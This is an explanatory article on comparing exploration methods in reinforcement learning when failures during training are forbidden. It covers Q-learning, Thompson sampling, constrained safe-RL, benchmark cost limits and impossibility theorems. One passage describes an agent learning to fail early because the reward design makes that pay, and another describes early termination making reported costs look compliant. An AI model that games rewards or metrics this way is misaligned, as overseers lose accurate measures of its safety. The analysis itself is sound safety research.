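# Comparing exploration strategies in reinforcement learning when failures during training are forbidden

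## Background: learning by trial when no trial may fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher scores. Because nobody shows it the right action, it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those results will be bad. In a video game, a bad result means losing a few points. For a robot that works beside people or a controller for a power grid, even one accident may be unacceptable.

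Researchers have proposed many ways to learn without failing during training, but comparing them is difficult. In an ordinary experiment, each program can fail as often as it needs to, and the evaluator measures how well it performs at the end. When no trial may fail, the failures during training are the main result, and fairly small choices by the evaluator can determine which method ranks best.

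### A grid with two fatal squares

A grid of twelve squares is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | | | |
| Middle row | | | | |
| Bottom row | start | fatal | fatal | goal |

The state of the learner, or agent, is the square it occupies. It has four actions: up, down, left and right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. A move onto the goal earns a reward of +10, a move onto a fatal square earns −100, and every other move earns −1. Reaching the goal or a fatal square ends the episode, which is one attempt from the start square. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The best policy here goes up, along the middle row and down to the goal in five moves, for a return of 6. A more cautious policy uses the top row and takes seven moves,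 for a return of 4.

Suppose the agent has found only the top route. It can repeat that route (exploitation) or try an unfamiliar move in case something better exists (exploration). It needs to explore to find the middle route, but exploring is also how it finds the fatal squares. On this grid, "failure" means stepping onto a fatal square.

### The tabular agent

A tabular agent stores a separate value for each pair of state and action and does not generalise between them. The best-known example is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. Its table entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the agent corrects one entry:

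Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new square. The maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how heavily later rewards count.

With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and a table full of zeros, the entry for "right from the start square" begins at 0, like the entries for all the harmless moves. Once the agent has made that move and hit the fatal square, the entry becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−100 + 0 − 0) = −50. A second failure takes it to −75. The table contains no information about the danger before the first failure, and each failure updates only the entry for the move that caused it. The agent can also enter the same square from above, and the entry for that move is still 0. The grid has three such moves, so a tabular agent must fail three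 times before it has recorded them all.

Most tabular agents explore by epsilon-greedy choice. The agent takes the action with the highest entry with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks any action at random. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, it picks each action at random on 2.5 per cent of steps. An agent that already knows the middle route passes three squares where one of the four actions is fatal, so it still fails in about 7 of every 100 episodes. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) point out in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of exploration takes no account of risk, and that its randomness can cause failures even after learning is over.

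Setting ε to zero does not stop an untrained agent from failing. When the agent tries a harmless move, that move's estimated value drops to −0.5, because every move earns a reward of −1. The untried fatal move is still valued at 0, so it looks best. A purely greedy agent therefore makes the fatal move, a step to the right, during its second stay on the start square at the latest.

### The Bayesian agent

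A Bayesian agent starts with a probability distribution over possible environments, called its prior, and updates it on what it observes. In the usual version, which *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) describes, the agent is uncertain where each action leads and tracks this uncertainty with counts.

Suppose the middle square in column 2 is wet. A move to the right from it usually works, but with some unknown probability p the agent slides down onto the fatal square below. Suppose also that the agent knows the rest of the map. With only two outcomes, a Beta distribution can represent its beliefs about p, and that distribution needs just two numbers, a count of slides and a count of safe crossings:

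Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + 1, b) after a slide, and Beta(a, b + 1) after a safe crossing.

The expected value of p is a / (a + b). If an action can lead to more than two squares, a Dirichlet distribution serves the same purpose, with one count for each possible next square. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes such a distribution for each state-action pair and gives 1 as the common starting count for each outcome when the designer has no better information.

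An agent that starts from Beta(1, 1), under which every value of p is equally likely, expects to slide half the time. After eight safe crossings, its belief is Beta(1, 9) and it expects to slide 10 per cent of the time. In a one-life run, which ends permanently at the first failure, the agent can never use an observed slide to guide a later crossing. Its estimate of p therefore depends only on the prior and the number of safe crossings so far.

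An agent with beliefs about p still needs a rule for choosing a route. The middle route returns 6 if the crossing works and −102 if it does not, so its expected return is 6 − 108p. That beats the top route's 4 only if p is below 1/54, or about 1.9 per cent. A greedy Bayesian agent uses its expected value of p in this calculation. If that value starts at 50 per cent, the agent takes the top route, learns nothing about the wet square, and so takes the top route in every later episode. It never fails, but it would also never discover that the square was harmless.

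Thompson sampling adds exploration by having the agent draw one value of p at random from its distribution at the start of each episode and act as though that value were true. Under Beta(1, 1), the draw falls below 1/54 about once in 54 episodes, and the agent then crosses. After eight safe crossings, it would choose the middle route in about 15 per cent of episodes.

This behaviour is attractive when no outcome is fatal. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) consider a choice among three actions with unknown success rates. The agent's beliefs about them are Beta(600, 400), Beta(400, 600) and Beta(4, 6), with the first number now counting successes. A greedy agent picks the first action indefinitely. An epsilon-greedy agent explores the second action, which is almost certainly worse, as often as the third, about which it knows little. Thompson sampling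 picks the three with probabilities of roughly 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it explores where the results might change its decision. A wasted trial in that problem means one missed reward, but on the wet square it can end the run. Thompson sampling is therefore the more dangerous agent here, because it tries uncertain actions that might turn out to be best.

Even that ranking depends on the prior. With starting counts of 1 and 99, the expected value of p is 1 per cent, and the greedy agent crosses in its first episode. A more thorough Bayesian agent would treat the counts as part of the state and plan for what it could learn from each crossing. This planning problem has infinitely many states, so an agent can solve it exactly only over a limited number of future steps, as *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* explains.

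### The safe-RL agent

To both agents so far, a fatal square is merely a place with a very low reward. A safe-RL agent has an explicit safety mechanism as well. The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the environment returns a cost, separate from the reward, that marks unsafe steps. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this form:

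maximise E[ Σ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, both sums run over an episode, E is the expected value, and d is the cost limit the designer chooses. On the grid, the cost is 1 for entering a fatal square and 0 otherwise. Since a failure ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of failing in that episode.

The argument for keeping the two signals apart is that a designer cannot tell how safe an agent will be just by looking at the size of the penalty. Ray and colleagues point out that the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. In the grid, the reward of −100 made the wet crossing worthwhile at any risk below 1.9 per cent. A reward of −10 would raise that threshold to 11 per cent, a figure that the designer never chose and might not think to work out. In a CMDP, the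 designer sets the permitted risk directly.

The safe-RL chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers several mechanisms, including Lagrangian penalties, safety critics and action filters. A Lagrangian penalty subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises that multiple while the cost exceeds the limit. A safety critic is a learned estimate of the future cost from a given state and action. An action filter checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes another if the first looks unsafe.

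These methods differ considerably in what they can do at the start of training. With a penalty or a critic trained from scratch, the agent learns from failures that have already happened, so it is in about the same position as the tabular agent. A filter can work from the first step, but only if someone has built it correctly beforehand. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez likewise say that learned models that replace unsafe actions help only as far as the models are reliable.

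The labels "Bayesian" and "safe RL" also overlap. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an agent that is Bayesian, because it keeps Dirichlet counts, and is designed for safe exploration.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define safe reinforcement learning as covering constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition includes two different kinds of safety. Training safety means that the agent avoids failures while it learns, whereas deployment safety means that the finished policy avoids them, however many occurred during training.

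Q-learning can learn a safe policy and still fail repeatedly during training. In cliff walking, a standard exercise on a larger grid of the same kind, falling off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and the agent never falls if it follows that path without exploring. During training with ε = 0.1, however, it keeps falling and collects less reward than it would with the closely related algorithm Sarsa. Sarsa's update uses the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones, so it learns a longer path away from the edge. An evaluator who looks only at finished policies will prefer Q-learning because its path is shorter.

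Algorithms built for safety show a similar gap. Ray and colleagues tested several on 18 simulated robot tasks. One added a Lagrangian penalty to a common learning algorithm, and its final policies exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6 per cent of the excess without the penalty. Over all of training, however, its cost per step was still about a quarter of the unpenalised algorithm's. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts only cost above the limit, but the algorithm evidently took many unsafe steps before it reached an acceptable policy.

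Failures during training hardly matter in a simulator, because it can be restarted after a crash. In the real world, a failure early in training can do as much harm as one at the end. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world because they thought simulators would not capture things like how people respond to an AI system.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems. Its example is a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues noted that common exploration methods either act at random or treat unexplored actions optimistically, and make no attempt to avoid danger. They also suspected that a strategy that follows one plan over many steps could do more harm than random actions. Thompson sampling with one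 draw per episode is such a strategy.

Engineers programmed agents by hand to avoid failures. For instance, a helicopter that is learning to fly can have a fixed routine that takes over and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when there are only a few ways to fail and the designers know them all in advance, but doubted that it would work for a power grid. They also suggested having the agent learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. Both methods give the agent knowledge that it did not gain during the run itself, and without some such knowledge no agent can rule out failure altogether.

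### What a single score mixes together

Ranking the three agents by how many runs each one survives on the grid may not show which exploration method is better, even though it will appear to.

One agent may survive more often than another because it has more knowledge. Suppose the safe-RL agent has a filter that blocks the three fatal moves, and on a dry grid it survives every run while the Q-learning agent survives almost none. If we give the Q-learning agent the same filter, it also survives every run, even though it still chooses at random one step in ten, so the filter accounts for the whole difference in survival.

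The agents also differ in what they treat as safe. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects several definitions. Under one, an agent is safe if it never reaches a state that people have labelled unsafe. Under another, it is safe if it can always get back to the states it has visited. A CMDP agent instead has to keep its average cost within a limit. With a limit of 0.05, it may fail in one episode out of twenty and still meet its specification. In a one-life run of 100 episodes, an agent that fails at that rate reaches the end about 6 times in 1,000, so it scores very poorly on a count of surviving runs.

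To pull exploration method, starting knowledge and standard of safety apart, the evaluator has to settle a series of questions, preferably before any agent runs. A reader who is judging someone else's comparison can put the same questions to it, in the same order:

1. Which events count as failures, and does a run end at the first one or start again?
2. What would an agent need in order to have no failures at all, and does the test provide it?
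3. What does each agent know before the scored run begins?
4. Which environments will the agents face, and does any of them favour one agent from the outset?
5. How will the evaluator measure safety over the whole of training?
6. How will the evaluator measure reward, and how does it count for an agent that did not survive?
7. How much tuning does each agent get, and how many independent runs?

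## Deciding what counts as a failure and what happens after one

On the grid, failures are easy to identify because the designer marked two squares as fatal. In most environments, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure and what happens after one, and both decisions affect which agent performs best in the comparison.

### Four definitions of failure

The simplest definition of failure is a list of states that people have labeled unsafe. The agent fails when it enters one of them. Ray and colleagues used labels of this kind in Safety Gym, their suite of 18 robot tasks. A robot receives a cost of 1 on each step on which it does something on the list, such as entering a hazard circle, touching a fragile vase or pressing the wrong button. People choose what goes on the list, and their choice can differ even between versions of the same task. In the task where a robot drives to a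 goal, hitting a vase counts as a failure in the harder version but not in the easier one. An evaluator who relies on labels has to trust that whoever wrote the list thought of everything that matters.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines safety without a list of failures. It uses ergodicity, the property that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and counts it as a failure when the agent enters a state from which it cannot return. This covers dangers that nobody listed, such as a ditch that a robot can drive into but not out of. It also captures much of what makes a mistake serious. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that an agent in an ergodic environment can recover from every mistake, so there is no real danger. Much of reinforcement learning assumes an ergodic environment, but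 most physical machines would break before they had explored their surroundings.

Ray and colleagues object that the definition rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. In the grid, reaching the goal ends the episode and no move leads back out, so a strict test of returnability rejects the goal along with the fatal squares. Ray and colleagues still accept that returnability can be a good rule of thumb in robotics. The definition is also hard to apply exactly. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* proves that finding the best policy among those guaranteed to be safe is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Its efficient alternative is safe but may miss the best way to explore.

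An evaluator may need to count getting stranded as a failure, as well as entering an unsafe state. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested a simulated rover on terrain that included a crater and a hill. One version of the rover avoided unsafe ground but did not check that it could get back. It soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target and stopped exploring. A definition that covers only unsafe states would not count this as a failure. Another version checked only that it could return, treated every state as reachable, and explored unsafely. The full method, which checked both, explored over 80 per cent of the area that the rover could safely reach.

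A CMDP limits only the expected cost, so a single unsafe step does not count as a failure in itself. A bound on the probability of failure, or chance constraint, comes closer to the everyday meaning of safety:

P( Σ cₜ ≥ C ) ≤ δ

Here C is the amount of cost that counts as a failure, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of reaching it. If each unsafe step costs 1 and C is also 1, the constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. That probability is never higher than the expected cost, so limiting the expected cost to 0.01 also limits the probability to 1 per cent. An expected-cost limit of 1 or more would allow every episode to contain an unsafe step.

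In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) measured both the average cost per episode and the share of episodes without an unsafe step. On one navigation task, the average cost was 17 for TRPO-Lagrangian, a common learning algorithm with a Lagrangian penalty, and 18 for their own algorithm, SB-TRPO. But TRPO-Lagrangian completed 79 per cent of its episodes without an unsafe step, and SB-TRPO only 68 per cent. Both would meet a cost limit of 25, even though at least one in five of each algorithm's episodes contained an unsafe step.

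The evaluator also has to say what period δ covers, because a small risk in each episode adds up over a long run. If the aim is a run without failures, δ should cover the whole run.

### How much failure a "safe" benchmark allows

Most benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning use the expected-cost definition, and their limits are far from zero. In their Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps. An agent that exactly meets this limit is unsafe on 2.5 per cent of its steps. The simpler robots trained for ten million steps, which is 10,000 episodes, so such an agent takes

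25 × 10,000 = 250,000

unsafe steps during training without ever exceeding the limit. For the four-legged robot, which trained for 100 million steps, the figure is 2.5 million. These are not all separate accidents, because a robot that stays in a hazard circle for ten steps collects ten units of cost. Even if every visit lasted that long, though, 250,000 unsafe steps would mean 25,000 visits.

Ray and colleagues did not build the limit of 25 into the environments and left the choice to whoever designs the system, but other researchers have kept using 25. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to every scenario in Bullet Safety Gymnasium, a similar suite. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, use it on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym.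 For a small task of their own, they chose a limit of 5 in episodes of at most 50 steps. That allows one unsafe step in ten, four times the rate under Ray and colleagues' limit.

An agent with a score of zero violations may therefore still have failed many times. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) reports how far an agent's cost exceeded the budget during training, so an agent that always stayed within the budget scores zero. With a budget of 25, an agent with a cost of 24 in each of 10,000 episodes would score zero despite taking 240,000 unsafe steps.

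Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive cost limit makes sense only for costs such as battery use or wear. They consider no amount acceptable when a cost represents a catastrophe, so they define failure as any cost at any time and require the probability of failure to be zero. They also tested a looser standard by giving the existing algorithms a limit of 15 instead of 0. On the easier tasks, the algorithms became less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but the algorithms became clearly less safe.

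Even this strict standard applies only to the finished policy. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation or another setting where violations do no harm, and they do not study safe exploration. A cost limit of zero in a published comparison therefore does not show that anyone tried to prevent failures during training.

### Four failure rules

After defining what counts as a failure, the evaluator needs to set a rule for what happens when one occurs. This rule determines how much the agent can learn from the failure.

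| Failure rule | What happens | What the agent can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Count and continue | The evaluator records the failure and the episode goes on | What led to the failure, what came after it and how to get out |
| Reset | The agent returns to a start state and keeps its knowledge | What led to the failure, but not what would have come after it |
| One life | The run ends for good | Nothing it can use |
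| Outside guard | A separate mechanism blocks the action before it takes effect | That the guard blocked the action, if the agent receives a signal, but not what the action would have done |

Safety Gym records a cost when the agent enters an unsafe state and lets the episode continue. Its hazard circles are not solid, so a robot can drive into one and out the other side. This gives the agent plenty of information about unsafe states. It is a reasonable model of breaking a speed limit, but a poor model of driving off a cliff, because a robot that did so could not carry on.

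When training resets after a failure, the benefit of that failure depends on what the agent retains. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms without a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent can reuse for learning, have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Resetting a physical robot also requires somebody to repair or replace it. A simulator can reset without this work, so the score usually leaves it out.

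In a one-life run, the failure is useful only to the evaluator, who learns when it happened and must keep that information from the next run. If the next agent starts with data from the failed one, the series of one-life runs becomes a single reset run.

An outside guard lets an agent attempt a dangerous action without suffering the result, which makes it harder to decide what counts as a failure. In Circle2D, a small task from Eckel and colleagues, the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. In one version the circle is solid, so the environment undoes any attempt to enter and adds a cost of 1. In another version with the same layout, the agent can enter and incurs a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. A further setting resets the environment whenever a cost occurs. With these options, an evaluator can try several failure rules on one task.

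During training, costs were higher with the open circle. TRPO-Lagrangian collected about 24 units of cost per 100 training steps when the circle was open, because it learned to drive straight through, and about 11 when it was solid. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to respect the cost limit at every update, collected about 12 with the open circle and 9 with the solid one. After training, costs were higher with the solid circle. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 11.6 per episode with the solid circle and 9.4 with the open one, while CPO averaged 19.6 and 7.0. CPO's finished policies therefore looked nearly three times as unsafe with the solid circle, even though they could not enter it and every unit of cost was a blocked attempt. Eckel and colleagues averaged these results over only three runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. However, the cost has two meanings because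 of how the task is designed, and an evaluator can avoid this problem by counting blocked attempts and actual failures separately.

The wall of a simulated circle always holds, but other guards may let some failures through. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that approximate filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training on Safety Gymnasium tasks. *CAPSULE* (2026), which uses a learned model of the robot to correct the agent's actions, substantially reduced violations in every environment tested but did not eliminate them. An evaluator who uses a guard still has to choose one of the other three rules for the failures that get past it.

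### Two agents that change places

Suppose agent A learns quickly, failing with probability 0.04 on each of its first 500 steps and then never again. Agent B fails with probability only 0.001 on every step, but it never improves.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 100,000 steps with resets | 0.04 × 500 = 20 | 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 |
| Probability of surviving 100 steps in a one-life run | 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02 | 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 |

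With resets, A has a fifth as many failures as B. In one-life runs, about 17 of every 1,000 copies of A would reach step 100, compared with about 905 copies of B. An operator who can repair the robot after each crash and plans to use it for years should therefore prefer A, while an operator with one robot and a short job should prefer B.

The length of the test also affects the ranking. B takes 20,000 steps to reach 20 expected failures, so a reset test of 10,000 steps would show about 20 failures for A and 10 for B, and B would look better under both rules. In one-life runs, A's chance of survival would in theory overtake B's after about 20,400 steps, because A has stopped failing by then. But each chance would then be only about one in 700 million, so no experiment would detect the change.

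The example favors A in one respect, because it assumes that A becomes safe after 500 steps regardless of what has happened to it. If A improves by learning from its crashes, a one-life run prevents that improvement, because the few copies that reach step 500 have never crashed.

### When short episodes look safe

Early termination, which means ending an episode before its full length, can make an agent look safer than it is. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so cost per episode was a fair basis for comparison, but it isn't when episode lengths differ. For example, one robot might walk for 1,000 steps and be unsafe on 30 of them, while another falls over after 100 steps, having been unsafe on 20. Under a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, only the one that falls would pass. Yet over 100,000 steps, it would take 20,000 unsafe steps, compared with 3,000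 for the robot that walks.

Eckel and colleagues found a case of this in a Safety Gymnasium task where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, an algorithm that discourages unsafe behaviour with a barrier function, but TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were also much shorter. Eckel and colleagues then measured the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. In the worst cases, this share averaged 85 per cent for TRPO-Lagrangian and 76 per cent for SAC-LB, and they concluded that SAC-LB had explored more safely in this early phase. That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the calculation used the worst of every ten episodes for TRPO-Lagrangian but single episodes for SAC-LB. Over the whole of training, TRPO-Lagrangian also had a much lower cost per step, 0.17 against 0.73.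 Still, the difference in episode length alone makes the early cost curves misleading.

Training can even encourage an agent to end its episodes early. Suppose a move onto a fatal square of the grid ended the episode but gave the ordinary reward of −1 instead of −100. An agent that had not yet found the goal would get −1 for failing at once and −20 for wandering safely for twenty moves, so it would learn to fail. If each step gives a positive reward, ending the episode on failure discourages failing, because the agent loses the reward it could still have collected.

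*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a software library of safe-RL algorithms, includes methods that use early termination as a safety mechanism, stopping an episode once its cost goes beyond a set range. According to a footnote, this is why some of these methods have a reported cost of exactly 25.00. The number comes from the stopping rule and is the same whether the agent took 30 steps or 900 to reach it. A reader who compares it with the limit of 25 would conclude that the method had just met the safety requirement, when the episode had actually ended before the cost could rise further.

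To prevent this, the evaluator should fix the length of a run in steps rather than episodes, and report the episode lengths. The evaluator should also write the failure rule in one sentence before any agent runs. For a one-life test on the grid, it could be: "A failure is any arrival on a fatal square, whether the agent chose the move or slid there; the first failure ends the run for good; no guard blocks any move; reaching the goal starts a new episode in the same run; and a run without a failure ends after 100,000 moves."

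## What zero failures requires

Once the failure rule is written down, the evaluator can ask whether any agent could guarantee a run without a failure. In some environments, no agent can, however well it explores.

### One fatal door

Suppose a corridor has N doors that look identical. An evaluator has placed a fatal drop behind one of them at random. The others give different rewards, which the agent can collect each time it opens them. Whichever door the agent opens first, it dies with probability 1/N. Q-learning, Thompson sampling and a safe-RL agent with an untrained critic all face this same risk. A Bayesian agent with the right prior can calculate the risk exactly but cannot lower it. The only way to avoid the risk is to open no door, which earns the agent nothing.

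More exploration increases the risk. An agent that plans to try k of the N doors before settling on one dies with probability k/N. With ten doors, an agent that plans to try five dies half the time, and one that plans to try all ten always dies.

The argument also works without random placement. Suppose two environments each have a left door and a right door. In the first, the left door is fatal and the right door gives a reward of 1. In the second, the doors are swapped. The agent observes the same things in both environments until it opens a door, so the probability that it opens a given door first is the same in both. Let p be the probability that it opens the left door first, and q the probability that it opens the right door first. It fails with probability at least p in the first environment and at least q in the second. An agent that is certain to be safe in both must have p = q =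 0, so it never opens either door. If it always opens a door, then p + q = 1, so it fails with probability at least 1/2 in at least one environment.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Researchers in neighbouring fields have found the same limit. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) states that learning with no violations is impossible unless the learner starts with a set of actions guaranteed to be safe. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024), a paper on controlling systems with unknown dynamics, makes the same point about the first action.

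A score of zero failures among unmarked hazards therefore means that the agent was lucky, did nothing, or had starting knowledge. Luck is quite plausible. With 100 doors, an agent that picks one and keeps opening it has about an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of surviving 20 independent runs. An agent that does nothing earns a return of zero. To detect starting knowledge, the evaluator can run the agent many times in both members of a pair like the one above. If it always survives and still earns reward in both, it must be getting information that distinguishes them before it opens a door.

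### Agents that try everything

The doors involve a single decision. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, proves a theorem that suggests a more sophisticated agent with a long life would not do better. The theorem applies to agents that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, a property Lattimore and Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011).

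A strongly asymptotically optimal agent satisfies the following condition, with probability 1, in every environment that a computer could simulate:

V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as the history h grows

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V(h) is the agent's expected discounted reward from that point on, and V*(h) is the highest expected discounted reward any policy could achieve from there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the values are scaled to the same range. The weak version of the guarantee requires only that the average gap go to zero, so the agent can keep making mistakes as long as they become rarer.

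Because of the phrase "from the same point", an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap meets the condition perfectly, since no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this and thought it was probably unavoidable. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good measure in general environments.

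The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, is that no sequence of actions leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or eventually stop getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself and keep its other abilities, though they accept that the word does not suit a chess program. For weakly optimal agents, the second outcome is slightly milder, since opportunities for destruction may continue, but no longer with any steady frequency.

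The proof uses a pair of lookalike environments, as the door argument does, but here the lookalike contains a prize. Suppose the agent would try some plan only nine times, despite having endless opportunities. A second environment is identical to the true one until the tenth attempt, after which it gives maximal reward forever. The agent's guarantee must hold there too, because a computer could simulate that environment. But the agent sees the same things in both environments, so it never makes the tenth attempt in either. Its performance in the second therefore stays short of the best possible, which contradicts the guarantee. So the agent must try every plan infinitely often from every situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans destroys it with probability at least ε per attempt, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, that is under 1 per cent after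 500 attempts.

The version of Thompson sampling designed for arbitrary computable environments is weakly asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues add that their results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents, even where the No Heaven assumption fails. When no failure is allowed, a guarantee that an agent will eventually perform optimally in any environment is a reason for concern, though it is usually considered a strength.

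The theorem concerns an endless run and gives no time by which disaster must occur, so an agent it covers could still survive a test of 100,000 steps. It also does not apply to an agent that starts with enough knowledge to rule out some environments.

It also doesn't apply to an agent that stops exploring, as a Bayes-optimal agent may. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. Cohen and colleagues thought this reasonable given the alternative, and left open whether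 some guarantee stronger than matching a mentor's performance could avoid dooming the agent.

### An agent that may decline to act

An agent that cannot safely try everything needs a way to decide what to avoid. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study this decision in a simplified setting. In each round, the agent sees an input, a point in n-dimensional space, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing means following a policy prepared in advance, and its reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The agent sees the result only if it commits.

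Liaw and Plaut assume that the prepared policy earns a positive reward at one completely familiar input, the origin, and they treat an input's distance from the origin as its unfamiliarity. They also assume that the reward for committing is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. They measure success by regret, which here is the reward lost compared with making the better choice in every round.

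The first negative result concerns agents that commit in the first round whatever the input is. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, any such agent has infinite expected regret under the reward function 1 − L × distance, because the first commitment alone has an expected loss of at least L × (average distance) − 1. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing blindly does not help. An infinite average is a rather special condition, and with inputs in a bounded range the expected loss would be finite, though it could still be ruinous. With L = 1, an agent that commits at a distance of 1,000 can lose 999, and it would need 999 perfect rounds to make up for that.

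The second negative result shows that caution is not always enough. Suppose a run has T rounds and every input lies at distance T from the origin. Committing gives a reward of 1 under one reward function and 1 − LT under another, and the agent cannot tell which it faces until it commits. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single commitment loses 999 in the bad case, while never committing forgoes 1,000 in the good case. Either way the regret is proportional to the length of the run, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

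Between these extremes Liaw and Plaut have a positive result. Their algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into small cubes. It always abstains outside the region. Inside, it commits in each cube until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful, and from then on it abstains in that cube. For a run of 10,000 rounds the radius is about 9.2. The expected regret is at most of the order of

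(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ² describes the noise in the rewards. For any fixed distribution of inputs this grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round does go to zero. The inputs have to be independent draws from that distribution, and the algorithm needs to know L, σ² and T beforehand. The guarantee also weakens quickly as inputs become more complex, because the exponent of T is 2/3 when n = 1 and already 11/12 when n = 10.

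An algorithm with low regret can still fail during training. Inside the trusted region, this one commits wherever committing *might* be good, and it learns that a cube is harmful by incurring harm there. Liaw and Plaut intend this, since they allow mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic. An evaluator whose failure rule forbids any loss would end the run at the first such mistake. Liaw and Plaut also assume that abstaining is harmless, which is true for a robot arm that can stop moving but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

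### What makes safe exploration possible

To explore without failing, an agent needs an initial set of safe decisions and a way to learn about an untried decision without taking it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) explain in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* why it needs both. The agent may fail at its first step if it has no safe decisions to start from, and unless the hazard has some regularity, it cannot judge any other decision until it has tried it.

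**A known safe starting policy** meets the first need. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) assumes a set of safe states that the agent can safely move between. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent starts with policies whose cost stays below the limit, with some margin, in every model of the environment it still considers possible. It therefore has at least one policy it can use, except in the small share of cases where its statistical estimates fail. Even with a safe start, Sridharan and Yoo's lower bound shows that no safe algorithm can bring its average regret to zero if earning reward and learning about the constraint conflict too strongly.

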